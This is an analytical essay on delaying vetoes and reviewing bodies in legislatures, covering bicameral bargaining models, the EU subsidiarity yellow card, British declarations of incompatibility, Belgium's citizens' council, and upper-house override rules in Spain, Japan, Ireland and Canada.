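*Bicameral Negotiations* (Tsebelis and Money 1995) models this idea by adapting the economist Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining game, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each refusal. In the adapted version, the players are the two houses, and they divide control over the text. A house gets less if it is more impatient. According to *The process of intercameral bargaining* (Tsebelis and Money 1997), legislators are impatient because they want to look efficient, because they have a fiscal or political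 crisis to resolve, or because they fear that some of the bill's supporters will defect.

In a simplified version, the possible texts lie on a line from the Assembly's favorite, which is worth 1 to the Assembly, to the Senate's favorite, which is worth 0 to the Assembly, the same as having no law. Any value one house gives up goes to the other.

The Assembly can impose its own text after n more rounds. Its discount factor, d, is how much it values a law passed one round later, as a fraction of how much it values the same law passed now. If the later law is worth 95 per cent as much to the Assembly, d is 0.95. Waiting two rounds reduces the fraction to d × d, and waiting n rounds reduces it to dⁿ.

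Now the Senate proposes a compromise. The Assembly will accept anything worth at least dⁿ and reject anything less, because it would do better by waiting. The Senate gets nothing if the Assembly waits, so it offers dⁿ and keeps the remaining 1 − dⁿ.

| Assembly's discount factor | Senate's share with one round left | With two rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |

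A discount factor of 0.5 can be plausible even though few people think a good law loses half its value in a few months, because the factor also covers the risk that the law will never pass. If there is an even chance that the government's coalition will collapse before the next round, waiting one round halves the expected value of the law, even to deputies who do not mind the delay itself.

These shares are the most the Senate could get, because the simplified version assumes that the Senate makes the last offer and the Assembly can only accept it or wait. If the Assembly made that offer instead, the Senate would get nothing, since it would gain nothing by refusing. If the houses take turns, the result lies in between. Suppose two rounds remain and d is 0.9, but the Assembly makes an offer now and the Senate makes one next round. The Senate could get 10 per cent next round. If its own discount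 factor is also 0.9, that is worth 9 per cent today, so the Assembly can settle by offering 9 per cent instead of 19. Unlike in the simplified version, the Senate's share here depends on its own patience.

The simplified version also assumes that each house acts as one player, that they disagree along a single line, and that each knows how patient the other is. The Senate did not act as one player on the assisted dying bill, because it could not agree on a text. The houses also can't always know how patient the other is. If both knew everything, they would settle at once and the Assembly would never need the last word, but it has used it 494 times. Tsebelis and Money therefore add a version in which the Senate does not know how patient the Assembly is. Senators may then hold out to see whether the deputies give in, and the bargaining takes longer.

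### What the French data show

France suited a test of this second version because the Senate's membership changed little between 1959 and 1986, while the Assembly went from a Gaullist majority to a Socialist one. Nobody can observe a discount factor directly, so *The outcomes of intercameral bargaining* (Tsebelis and Money, 1997) estimated impatience from how strong and how broad the governing coalition was. It predicted that senators would be least sure of the Assembly's patience, and bills would take longest, when the balance between the parties did not clearly favor either side.

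The French records did not give the number of rounds for each bill, so the authors counted how often the houses agreed early, meaning within one or two rounds. They concluded that the data fitted the model, but they ran statistical tests only for 1959 to 1980 and compared the years of Socialist government after 1981 less formally. By their estimates, early agreement would be rarest when the Left's strength in the Assembly was somewhere between 44 and 67 per cent, depending on the equation. In the years they tested, it never rose above 40.5 per cent, so the tests could show early agreement becoming rarer as the Left grew, but not the predicted increase once the Left clearly dominated.

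These tests measured how long bargaining lasted, whereas the formula 1 − dⁿ predicts who gets what. The evidence on who gets what comes from case studies of six laws from 1971 to 1981. One contrast fits the formula well. The Senate won many concessions on the 1974 reform of state broadcasting, which Parliament passed in ten days, but could not get what it wanted on a 1973 bill about shops and crafts.

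The same contrast also fits a rival explanation, that the Senate's influence depends on its relations with the president. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose allies were strong in the Senate, had become president shortly before the broadcasting reform. *Tsebelis and Money*, Wikisum's anonymous student notes on the book, reports that Tsebelis and Money thought this explanation predicted the outcomes accurately but could not account for the Senate's influence when the two houses wanted different things. According to the same notes, they admitted that six laws were too few to establish a cause.

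The analysis also assumes that legislators are more patient about important bills, because a good result matters more than a quick one, but acknowledges that pressure to act could make them less patient. This assumption affects whether an upper house is expected to be weaker or stronger on important bills. Russell's finding that the House of Lords won more often on major issues than on minor ones fits the opposite assumption better, although it comes from another country and has other possible explanations.

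Later work has built on the model without settling the point. König (2001) extended it to study how party majorities affect conflict between two chambers, and noted that one would expect less conflict when similar majorities control both. The French figures fit this expectation. From 1981 to 1985, when the Left held the Assembly most of the time and the Right held the Senate, the Assembly had the last word on 40 per cent of laws. From October 2002 to September 2011, when the Right held both, the Assembly had the last word on one law out of 452. Party differences are enough to explain this pattern, without impatience.

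The years since 2022 are a better test, because the Assembly changed while the Senate stayed on the centre-right. President Macron's supporters had a majority in the Assembly for almost all of the period from October 2017 to September 2022, and the Assembly used its last word to pass 22 per cent of laws. In the following three years no government had a majority there, and the figure fell to 6 per cent. One would expect this drop if governments that feared defections settled with the Senate instead of risking another round.

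This evidence is only suggestive. From September 2024 the government included the Republicans, the largest party in the Senate, so the government and the Senate had less to disagree about. Also, 45 of the 56 laws passed in 2024–25 began as members' bills, which may be less divisive than government bills. A proper test would measure how close the final text came to what each house wanted at the start.

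### The same delay on a calm day and an urgent one

If the model is even roughly right, the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much bargaining power it gives the reviewing body. A year's delay gives little when the deciding body is secure and the matter can wait, but a great deal when a majority is about to break up or a deadline is close. This is why the House of Lords is strongest at the end of a parliament.

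The government can weaken the Senate by removing a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, going from two rounds to one cuts the Senate's share from 19 per cent to 10. In 2024–25 the government used the accelerated procedure for all its own bills that the Senate examined, apart from treaties and budget bills, according to the Sénat's annual report. Those that passed took 110 days on average, compared with 458 for members' bills without the procedure. But ministers have most reason to shorten the process when a bill is urgent, and urgency increases the Senate's share. If the discount factor falls to 0.7, a single round gives the Senate 30 per cent, more than the 19 per cent it could get from two rounds at 0.9.

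The formula also assumes that the deciding body obeys the rules. If that body can evade the veto, the reviewing body may have to settle for less. Suppose an assembly has a discount factor of 0.5 and one round to wait, so the reviewing body could ask for half. If evading the veto is worth 0.7 to the assembly, after allowing for the damage and the risk of failure, the assembly will refuse any compromise worth less than 0.7, and the reviewing body can get at most 30 per cent. In 1792, evasion looked better to the French Assembly than any offer the king was likely to make.

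A year's delay may matter very little to the assembly that wants a permanent ban on raising animals for food. If the assembly's majority is safe, the council might get a clearer definition of "animal". If an election is six months away and the governing party expects to lose, the council might get the permanence clause removed, provided the rules allow the assembly to change the text.

### Influence is a different thing from being right

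The model measures how far the final text moves towards what the reviewing body wants, but not whether the text is better. The formula gives an expert council and an ill-informed one the same share if they have the same power of delay and face the same assembly.

Some changes can benefit both sides, as when senators find a drafting mistake that the deputies also want to correct. Tsebelis and Money treat these changes separately from the contest over whose preferences win, and the formula covers only that contest. A government might accept a bad amendment because it has no time to argue, or reject a good one because it has time to wait.

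The council's bargaining power also depends on how urgent a decision is, and urgent decisions are not necessarily more likely to be wrong. Rushed decisions may well contain more mistakes, in which case the council would have power roughly where it is needed. But an emergency measure can be both urgent and right, and the council could delay it to win a concession on something else. If the ban on animal farming were a serious mistake but nobody was in a hurry to put it into effect, the council would have an excellent objection and almost no bargaining power.

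## Powers to demand a reasoned second look without stopping the law

Some reviewing bodies seem to change decisions even though they cannot delay them. National parliaments in the European Union, British judges and randomly chosen citizens in eastern Belgium can all press those in power to reconsider a question, but none of them can suspend a law. The bargaining formula does not explain this influence. Under the formula, a body with no power of delay would win no concessions, because the deciding body loses nothing by refusing to compromise.

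### The European Union's yellow card

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, then decide whether to adopt them. National parliaments can object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only when this is more effective than countries acting alone.

National parliaments in the EU have eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion against a proposed EU law, according to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*. Each parliament has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two. If the opinions represent a third of the votes, now 18 out of 54, the Commission must review the proposal under a procedure called the "yellow card". For proposals on justice and security, a quarter of the votes is enough. The Commission can then maintain, change or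 withdraw the proposal, but must give reasons.

Parliaments have reached the threshold three times.

| Year | Subject of the proposal | Commission's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The right to strike | Withdrew it | No law |
| 2013 | A European public prosecutor | Maintained it | 20 countries went ahead without the others |
| 2016 | Workers posted temporarily to another EU country | Maintained it | Became law in 2018 |

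The Commission never accepted that a proposal breached subsidiarity, even the one on strikes, which it withdrew because it expected too little support in the Council and the European Parliament. The national parliaments' opinions seem to have influenced the Commission more by indicating how the vote was likely to go than by persuading it that the proposal breached subsidiarity.

The voting rules help to explain the results. The proposals on strikes and the prosecutor needed the agreement of every government, so any one government could block them. Supporters of the prosecutor got around this through enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets some countries go ahead without the others (European Parliament, 2025). The proposal on posted workers needed only a weighted majority, and it became law even though 14 chambers in 11 countries objected and Hungary and Poland voted against it. The objections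 had the most effect where the objectors' governments could also block the law, though with only three cases this may be a coincidence.

In 2013 the Commission published its reasons about three weeks after the parliaments reached the threshold, which could suggest that its reviews were a formality. But it may also have been right to reject the parliaments' complaints. Parliaments can use a subsidiarity complaint to attack a policy they dislike for other reasons, and it is hard to argue that countries acting alone could best regulate workers who move between them.

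National parliaments rarely come close to the threshold. In 2022 they sent 32 reasoned opinions, and no proposal drew more than five, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)640* (2023). Even if all five had come from single-chamber parliaments, they would have carried only ten votes. The European Parliament calls the procedure too cumbersome and wants to give national parliaments 12 weeks instead of eight. The Commission opposes lowering the threshold, which it says would require changing the EU treaties, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

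A stronger version, the "orange card", applies when opinions represent a majority of the votes. If the Commission then maintains its proposal, either the European Parliament or 55 per cent of the Council's members can stop it. National parliaments have never triggered the orange card.

### Declarations of incompatibility in Britain

Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a higher British court can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Act stays in force, even against the person who won the case. Ministers have no legal duty to respond and Parliament has no duty to accept what they propose, though the government reports to a parliamentary committee on its responses to these declarations.

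In December 2004 Britain's highest court declared that the government's power to detain foreign terrorist suspects without trial was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Most of the detainees stayed in custody for nearly three more months, until Parliament replaced the power with "control orders", which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet.

The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) gives the latest official count of declarations, from October 2000, when the power came into force, to July 2025.

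| Outcome | Declarations |
|---|---|
| A higher court overturned the declaration | 13 |
| Parliament had already amended the law | 5 |
| Ministers amended the law by remedial order | 11 |
| Ministers or Parliament changed the law in another way | 16 |
| The government took "various measures" | 1 |
| Still open | 17 |
| Total | 63 |

A remedial order lets ministers amend an Act quickly, normally with the approval of both Houses. Of the 28 declarations whose cases are closed, 27 led to a change in the law, leaving out those that a higher court overturned and those that came after Parliament had acted.

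That proportion overstates how well the system works, because the ministry counts a case as closed only when somebody has dealt with it, so a case on which ministers refused to act could stay open. The dates of the open cases are better evidence. Only one of the 17 declarations dates from before June 2023, so very few have been ignored for long. Twelve of the 17 concern just two Acts, on the legacy of the conflict in Northern Ireland and on illegal migration.

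Higher courts overturned about a fifth of all declarations. If the higher courts were right, these declarations were mistaken, but they did little harm because the laws had stayed in force. A suspensive veto would have left the government without 13 valid laws while it appealed. But leaving laws in force also meant that a correct objection did not free the detainees of 2004.

### Whether the declarations are binding in practice

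The American legal scholar Mark Tushnet calls this kind of arrangement "weak-form" review, because the court judges the law but the legislature has the last word. Its defenders often describe it as a dialogue in which judges explain how a law affects people's rights and Parliament then decides, knowing the judges' view. Another scholar, Stephen Gardbaum, treats Britain, Canada and New Zealand as examples of a middle way between courts that can strike down laws and courts that must accept them.

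Aileen Kavanagh challenged this account in a 2015 article, *What's so weak about "weak-form review"?* She argued that because ministers and Parliament almost always comply with declarations, the British system works much more like one in which courts can strike down laws. Gardbaum replied that a legal power to refuse still matters even if a legislature seldom uses it.

The official count supports Kavanagh's description of what usually happens. Judges disagree about declarations often enough that a fifth are overturned on appeal, so Parliament would probably reject some if it weighed each one on its merits. The declarations that survive an appeal are presumably stronger, but it would be surprising if Parliament found nearly all of them convincing.

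Ministers also have a reason to comply even when a declaration doesn't convince them. Someone who wins a declaration but gets no remedy can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and Britain is bound by treaty to carry out that court's judgments. A minister who expects to lose there may prefer to change the law at once.

The idea of a dialogue better describes the choice of remedy. In 2018 the Supreme Court declared the law on civil partnerships, a legal alternative to marriage, incompatible with the convention because it discriminated by excluding opposite-sex couples. The court left the remedy to Parliament, which could have abolished civil partnerships but instead opened them to opposite-sex couples.

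The clearest refusal concerned prisoners' right to vote. A Scottish court declared the general ban incompatible in 2007, two years after the Strasbourg court had ruled against it. In 2011 the Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The government eventually let some prisoners on temporary release vote, but most prisoners still cannot vote in UK parliamentary elections. The ministry lists this case under "various measures". It shows that the power to refuse is real, as Gardbaum says, even when an international court has ruled.

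Kavanagh and Gardbaum can therefore both be right, since her argument is mainly about practice and his about legal power. But we can infer little from frequent compliance about how persuasive reasons are on their own, because British judges also have legal authority and the prospect of a Strasbourg judgment to support them, both of which a council of ordinary people would lack.

The law may also change after a declaration for another reason. In February 2024 the High Court in Belfast declared parts of the Northern Ireland Act incompatible, including its immunity from prosecution. The Conservative government appealed. Labour, which had promised in its manifesto to repeal the Act, won the election in July and dropped the appeal against these declarations that month. If the law then changes, the official count will record a successful declaration, although Labour had wanted the change anyway.

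### Citizens chosen by lot in eastern Belgium

The German-speaking Community of Belgium has its own 25-member parliament, which makes laws on matters such as schools and care. In 2019 it set up a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former citizens' assembly members. The council chooses a topic and calls a new citizens' assembly, also drawn by lot, to make recommendations. The assemblies mostly propose new policies, whereas the national parliaments and British judges object to particular laws or bills.

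Parliament does not have to adopt the recommendations, but it must answer them in public. *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) describes three meetings. At the first, the citizens present their recommendations. Four to six weeks later, politicians respond and must justify any rejection. After another year, they report on what they have done.

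The timetable can slip. The citizens' assembly on housing presented its 45 recommendations in March 2022, but the parliamentary committee did not give its opinion until July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. Parliament debated the report on what had been done in autumn 2023.

Gebauer and colleagues followed 45 recommendations from the first two citizens' assemblies, on care and on inclusive education. Politicians fully supported eight, partly supported 18 and refused ten. They said the other nine described things that already existed. These figures reflect what politicians said, because it was too early to measure what they had carried out.

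Even when politicians supported a recommendation, the citizens' influence was often limited. In 11 of the 18 cases of partial support, politicians changed the recommendation substantially, sometimes even its aim. The citizens' assembly on care wanted several kinds of nursing training that students could move between easily, partly to compete with Germany. Politicians feared that this would lower standards, and said they could not act without Belgium's other language communities. They instead proposed easier access for people who already had a basic qualification in care. Some of the recommendations with full support, such as training teachers in inclusive education, matched reforms already under way.

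Later figures cover what politicians did as well as what they supported. Mehr Demokratie, a German group campaigning for citizen participation, reports in *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four citizens' assemblies, in whole or in modified form. The first three assemblies alone had made 90, so parliament adopted fewer than half overall. The results include scholarships for student nurses and an advisory board for people with disabilities.

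The citizens often knew too little about existing policy. *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies* (Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues) reports that nobody briefed them on what the Community was already doing or had the power to do. That probably explains why a fifth of their recommendations asked for things that already existed. The council later decided to give participants an information booklet. According to *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025), organisers also encouraged citizens to explain the purpose of each recommendation, so that politicians could pursue it even if the proposed wording would not work as a law.

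Citizens' satisfaction is a poor guide to their influence. After the citizens' assembly on care, some members of the council resigned because an official they met to discuss nursing training was, in their view, "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage". Politicians responded by inviting the council to more committee meetings. The researchers saw no major discontent after the next citizens' assembly, although politicians refused nine of its 31 recommendations, compared with one of 14 on care. Better conversations may have made the refusals easier to accept without making politicians more likely to agree.

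The contact has also given politicians more influence over the citizens. The rules now require at least one topic to come from the parliamentary leadership. Velghe and colleagues think this could bring citizens into decisions earlier, but they warn that parliament's control over the agenda needs watching. If politicians choose the questions, they may find it easier to give answers that the citizens welcome.

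### Telling reconsideration from a formality

Many replies taken together are better evidence of whether a deciding body weighs objections than any single outcome. A body that weighs them should accept some and reject others, for reasons that fit each case. A single outcome does not prove whether anyone reconsidered, because a body may change its decision for other reasons, as the Commission did when it withdrew its strike proposal for lack of votes, or keep its decision because the objection was wrong.

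The Belgian replies look most like this. The Commission rejected the subsidiarity argument all three times, while British governments and Parliament have nearly always given way. But politicians would also accept some recommendations and refuse others if they were only picking the ones they already liked. Gebauer and colleagues attended all the citizens' assemblies' meetings and the follow-up meetings in parliament, and still found it hard to tell whether politicians were doing this.

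If the government had to publish its plans for care before the citizens' assembly met, anyone could check later which of the recommendations it accepted were new. The best evidence of influence would be a plan that politicians dropped because of an objection that nobody had raised before.

The region's most visible success would probably fail this test. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) credits citizens' recommendations with a ban on smartphones in schools that began in 2025. Schools in the French- and Dutch-speaking parts of Belgium introduced restrictions the same year, so the ban might well have happened without those recommendations.

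The quality of the written reply is weaker evidence of reconsideration. Skilled officials can defend a decision that nobody has reconsidered, and an assembly with AI advisers could answer an unassisted council fluently within minutes.

### What a duty to reply can replace

A duty to give reasons can achieve much of what a delay would when the deciding body has made a mistake it would be glad to correct. It also does little harm when the reviewing body is mistaken. The Belgian citizens who asked for services that already existed learned about them from the reply, without delaying a law for a year.

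The duty has much less effect when the deciding body knows what it wants and the objectors have no other power over it. The EU's national parliaments were most successful when their governments could block the proposal in the Council. British judges can usually expect ministers to comply, in large part because of the judges' legal authority. The Belgian citizens come closest to relying on reasons alone, and politicians often kept the general idea of a recommendation while changing what it would do.

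A written reply also cannot replace a delay. If the Lords could only have demanded reasons for the assisted dying bill, its supporters could have replied in the summer of 2025, while they still had a majority, and the bill would probably have become law.

A second look can change a permanent decision only if it happens before the decision takes effect. Suppose the assembly's permanent ban on raising animals for food takes effect at once, and the council's objection convinces the members two months later. They can admit in their reply that the council was right, but they can no longer repeal the ban. The yellow card avoids this problem because the Commission has to answer while the law is still a proposal. Requiring the assembly to reply before its ban takes effect would also avoid it, but that requirement would be a short suspensive veto, which the assembly could end by giving any written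 reply.

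## What the cases share and where they differ

The upper houses of Spain, Japan, Ireland and Canada can delay some decisions but not block them permanently, at least on paper. Their constitutions add several rules that the earlier cases lacked. The most unusual rule is Spain's, which lets the lower house end a delay either by gathering more votes or by waiting longer.

### More votes or more time

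The Spanish Senate has two months to consider a bill from the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, or 20 days if the government or Congress declares the bill urgent. It can amend the bill, and Congress then accepts or rejects each change by a simple majority. It can also veto the whole bill, but only by an absolute majority of senators and with a statement of reasons. According to La Moncloa's official translation, *Part III The Cortes Generales*, Congress can override a veto by passing its original text again, either immediately by an absolute majority or after two months by a simple majority.

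Congress has 350 members, so an immediate override takes 176 votes. Suppose a minority government has 165 votes, the opposition has 150, and a small party with 35 members abstains. The government is 11 votes short today, but its 165 votes will be enough in two months. It can offer the small party concessions for its votes or wait. The party can't ask for much, because the government will wait if the concessions would be worse for it than the delay.

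The Spanish rule resembles the two-threshold design that Bulmer had not found in any constitution, though its thresholds are lower. The assembly that wants to permanently ban raising animals for food could override the veto at once with 101 of its 200 votes. With only 100 votes to 80, it would have to wait. A large enough majority therefore escapes the delay, even when its members voted that way because of a shared error.

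The Spanish Senate's veto makes the least difference to laws on fundamental rights and the electoral system. These are organic acts, which need an absolute majority in Congress anyway, so a bill that has passed once had enough votes to override a veto. In 2024 the Senate took its full two months to veto an amnesty for people prosecuted over Catalonia's campaign for independence. Congress overrode the veto 16 days later by 177 votes to 172.

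Constitutional amendments in Spain follow a stricter rule, reproduced in TEPJF's *SPAIN*, a page of extracts published by Mexico's electoral court. They need a three-fifths majority in each house. If the houses can't agree, a two-thirds majority in Congress is enough, but only if an absolute majority of senators has approved the text, which gives the Senate an absolute veto over amendments.

### Japan, Ireland and Canada

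In Japan, the lower house needs two thirds of the members present to pass a bill again after the upper house has rejected or changed it. According to *Chapter 4. The Diet*, a translation of the constitution's rules on parliament, the lower house may also treat a bill as rejected if the upper house does not act on it within 60 days. The lower house needs no second vote on budgets and treaties, where its decision stands if a joint committee fails to reach agreement or the upper house does not act within 30 days. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2009) reported that on 27 March 2009 the budget came into force on the lower house's decision alone, while the related bills needed two thirds in a second vote.

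The Irish Senate has 90 days from the day it first receives a bill. If it rejects the bill, does nothing, or insists on amendments that the Dáil, the lower house, won't accept, the Dáil has another 180 days in which to resolve that the bill counts as passed. By contrast, Figgis (1922), in *Article 37*, explained a draft of the first Irish constitution under which a bill would count as passed after 270 days, without another vote in the Dáil.

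Ireland also has an exemption for emergencies, which the French Assembly lacked in 1792. According to the Irish Statute Book, the Dáil can shorten the Senate's 90 days if the government certifies that a bill is urgent and the president agrees. The law then expires after 90 days unless both houses extend it, so senators can do little to stop an emergency law at first but can later refuse to extend it.

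The Canadian Senate can block ordinary bills, but it can only delay many constitutional amendments. Under the *Canada Act 1982* (1982), if the Senate has not approved such an amendment within 180 days, not counting time when Parliament is dissolved or between sessions, the House of Commons can adopt it again and go ahead without the Senate. The rule covers changes to the Senate's own powers, but according to Library and Archives Canada's *Procedure for Amending the Constitution of Canada*, these also need the agreement of two thirds of the provinces, with at least half the population. The Canadian Commons therefore can't do what the British Commons did in 1949, when it weakened the Lords by itself.

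| Reviewing body | Length of delay | Override threshold | May the text change? | Who decides the second time | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French king, 1791 | About three to four years | Simple majority in two later legislatures | No | Newly elected deputies | King had to reply within two months |
| Norwegian king, 1814 | About six years at first | Simple majority in two later parliaments | No | Newly elected members | Counted as refusal |
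| House of Lords | At least 13 months from second reading | Simple majority | No, but the Commons can suggest changes | The Commons, with or without an election | Counts as rejection when the session ends |
| US president | No minimum | Two thirds of those voting in each house | No | Congress | Becomes law after ten days, or dies if Congress has adjourned |
| Indian state governor | No fixed limit | Simple majority | Yes | State legislature | The bill waits |
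| French Senate | No fixed limit | Simple majority, if the government asks for the vote | Yes, by adding Senate amendments | National Assembly | The shuttle continues |
| Spanish Senate | Up to two months, plus two more without an absolute majority | Absolute majority at once, simple majority later | Not after a veto | Congress | Goes to the king for assent |
| Japanese upper house | Up to 60 days | Two thirds of members present | No | Lower house | Lower house may treat silence as rejection |
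| Irish Senate | 90 days | Simple majority | Only by accepting senators' amendments | The Dáil | The Dáil may override, but only within 180 more days |
| Canadian Senate, some constitutional amendments | 180 days | Simple majority | No | The Commons, with or without an election | The Commons may vote again |

### Something new before the second vote

Members who vote twice on the same bill usually vote the same way if nothing has happened in between. On the morning of 19 June 2009, Japan's upper house rejected bills on piracy, taxes and pensions. The lower house passed all three again that day, according to The Japan Times (2009).

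A long delay can be just as ineffective. Oireachtas' *Constitution (Amendment No. 13) Bill, 1928* (1928) replaced the Irish Senate's 270-day delay with one of 18 months plus 60 days. Oireachtas' *Constitution (Amendment No. 23) Bill, 1934* (1936) records that a 1934 bill to abolish the universities' seats in the Dáil came back to the Senate in February 1936. It became law without the Senate's agreement, with no general election in the meantime. The Dáil used the same procedure that year to abolish the Senate itself, which returned under a new constitution in 1937.

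Under the present Irish constitution, after the Dáil has overridden the Senate, a majority of senators and a third of the Dáil can ask the president to refer the bill to the people. If the president agrees that the bill is important enough, it can become law only if, within 18 months, voters approve it in a referendum or the Dáil approves it after an election has brought in new members. This allows either the direct vote that Salle wanted in 1789 or the election that the French Assembly chose instead.

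Elections don't always change the result. Three successive Norwegian parliaments voted to abolish the nobility, but British MPs reversed their decision on assisted dying with no election and little new evidence. The MPs' first majority had been small and they had a free vote, whereas Japan's governing parties had a disciplined two-thirds majority. New members or evidence probably matter most when the majority is small or its members are already unsure.

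Legislatures can correct some mistakes without a delay. In 1862 the US Senate passed a bill, then unanimously rejected it on the day it received Lincoln's objections.

### When a delay becomes a block

The Japanese rule works as a delay in some years and a block in others, depending on the size of the government's majority in the lower house. In January 2008 the lower house overrode the upper house for the first time since 1951, according to the political risk firm RANE (2008). The bill let Japanese ships resume refuelling American and allied vessels in the Indian Ocean. The governing parties held 70 per cent of the lower house, so they could override even if a few of their members voted against the bill. By 2011 a different government held 64 per cent and could not override without help from the opposition.

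*Does the divided diet make a difference?* (Kawato and Masuyama 2015) lists how many new government bills passed in the same session that ministers introduced them. The table groups these figures by the government's position at the start of each year. It leaves out 2007 and 2010, when governments lost their upper-house majority partway through the year.

| Years | Majority in the upper house? | Two thirds of the lower house? | New government bills | Passed |
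|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | No | No | 443 | 91% |
| 2000–2006 | Yes | In some years | 910 | 93% |
| 2008–2009 | No | Yes | 176 | 82% |
| 2011–2012 | No | No | 189 | 72% |

The last two rows fit the idea that a high override threshold turns a delaying veto into a blocking one, because governments passed fewer bills when they could not override. But the governments of 1997 to 1999 couldn't override either, and they passed almost as many of their bills as governments that controlled both houses. An upper house that can block a bill may still choose to pass it, so the threshold sets only the limit of its power. The figures also cover few years, and a different party took power in 2009.

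Without a deadline, a reviewing body can block a decision even when its veto is easy to override, as happened in Tamil Nadu. The French shuttle has no time limit either, but the government can end it. The lack of a deadline therefore does the most harm when only the reviewing body can end the wait.

Even a fixed deadline can fail if it falls after the parliamentary session ends. On 6 November 2026 Japan's lower house voted to cut the tax on food from 8 per cent to 1 per cent for two years. The governing coalition held about three quarters of the lower house but had no majority in the upper house, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc pushes tax cut bill through lower house amid criticism* (2026). The session was due to end on 12 December, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Cabinet approves bill for 1st food consumption tax cut* (2026). The coalition could override a rejection by the upper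 house at once. But if the upper house did not vote, the 60-day deadline would not expire until January, and the coalition could use the override in that session only by extending the session.

An upper house that expects to lose may therefore do better by staying silent. Japan's upper house delayed an electoral reform bill this way in 2013. The lower house passed the bill on 23 April but had to wait until 24 June to override (The Japan Times, 2013). Spain's rule removes this advantage, because a bill goes ahead unless a majority of senators vote against it and give their reasons. That rule would also have prevented a few peers from using up the time for the assisted dying bill.

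### Whether the text improves

An identical-text rule discourages improving a bill between the first vote and the override, as the assisted dying bill showed. But it may encourage governments to improve a bill earlier. Kawato and Masuyama describe three strategies for a Japanese government without an upper-house majority. It can write the bill to suit the opposition from the start, accept amendments as the bill goes through, or let the upper house reject it and then override. The first two strategies can change the text before the rule applies.

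Ministers can also compromise and still need the override. JURIST's *Japan parliament passes anti-terror bill with majority override* (2008) describes the refuelling bill as a compromise that covered only ships on anti-terrorism patrols, but the upper house still rejected it.

Allowing changes to the text does not guarantee a better law either. The French Senate, for example, had no agreed version of the assisted dying law to offer. The Spanish rule gives senators a reason to agree on changes, because Congress can accept their amendments by a simple majority but can override a veto only with its original text. Senators who mainly want a better law should therefore usually amend a bill rather than veto it.

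### How far the comparison carries

Ten arrangements are too few to separate the effect of a rule from other differences between countries. Spain and Japan have different thresholds, but they also differ in their parties, voting systems and habits of compromise. Comparing the same country over time helps, as with Japan's lower house before and after 2010, though the parties and their leaders changed there too. The famous disputes are also a poor sample, since a veto that brings down a king attracts more attention than one that leads ministers to correct a clause.

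The cases show more about whether decisions changed than about whether they improved. Improvement depends on how often each body is wrong and how much harm delay causes, and voting records don't measure either of these.

The largest gap in the evidence, as with the House of Lords, concerns decisions that people avoided making because they feared a veto. In Kawato and Masuyama's data, Japanese governments introduced an average of 130 new bills a year from 2000 to 2006, but only 88 in 2008 and 2009, after they had lost the upper house. Ministers may have held back some bills because they expected to lose them. But the number had already fallen to 103 in 2006, when the same parties controlled both houses, so fear of the upper house can't explain the whole decline. If ministers did hold back their most divisive bills, the 82 per cent pass rate in 2008 and 2009 makes it look as if the upper house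 prevented less than it did.

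## When a worse-informed body improves decisions by delaying them

Sieyès saw no reason to let a king delay the assembly when the king was more likely to be wrong, while Hamilton thought a president no wiser than the legislature could still catch its mistakes. A simple model can show the few quantities that determine which of them is right about a particular reviewing body.

### What a second opinion adds

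Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, treats upper houses, judicial review and similar arrangements as ways of getting a second opinion before the law changes. He assumes that everyone giving an opinion wants the same things and disagrees only about the facts or a policy's effects. That assumption suits a question such as what farmed animals feel, but it is less suited to a dispute over how much those feelings should count, because there a second opinion may simply come from people with different values.

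A second body may judge more calmly than the first, which is the usual argument for an upper house. It may also approach the question differently and notice something the first body missed. If the two bodies agree, the public has more reason to trust the decision, though disagreement can leave people less satisfied than a single opinion would have.

Only the argument about calm requires the second body to be the better judge. Vermeule's most extreme example of the value of a different perspective comes from Herodotus, who wrote that the Persians reconsidered their drunken decisions when sober and their sober decisions when drunk. A drunk person is a worse judge, but may notice or admit something that a sober person would not.

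Vermeule compares these benefits with the expense of a second opinion, the delay it causes, and the problem of how to decide when the two opinions conflict. Constitutions usually solve this problem by leaving the law as it is unless both bodies agree, which amounts to an absolute veto. If the second opinion is only advisory, the deciding body can weigh both opinions and choose. Vermeule therefore prefers advisory second opinions, all else being equal. That preference may not hold, however, if the deciding body would ignore advice more easily than a delay.

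A second opinion is worth more when the first body is often wrong, when waiting does little harm and when the stakes are high. Vermeule measures the stakes by the difference between the possible outcomes. Someone choosing between a guaranteed $1,000,000 and a guaranteed $1,000,001 has no reason to consult anybody, because the two large sums are almost the same.

### Why different mistakes can matter more than fewer mistakes

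Suppose an assembly approves 100 decisions, ten of which are bad because the assembly relied on a misleading source. One council relies on the same source, so it accepts all ten bad decisions. It also objects to five of the 90 good ones, which makes it right about 85 of the 100. A second council uses its own sources and objects to five of the bad decisions and 27 of the good ones. It is right about only 68, but its objections give the assembly a chance to correct half its mistakes, while the first council's objections give it no chance to correct any.

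Experts tend to make the same mistakes because they learn from the same teachers and read the same research. Vermeule points out that if medical schools teach a mistaken belief, a patient could consult twelve doctors without discovering the mistake. In laboratory experiments on estimating quantities, three to six opinions were enough to get most of the possible gain in accuracy from adding opinions.

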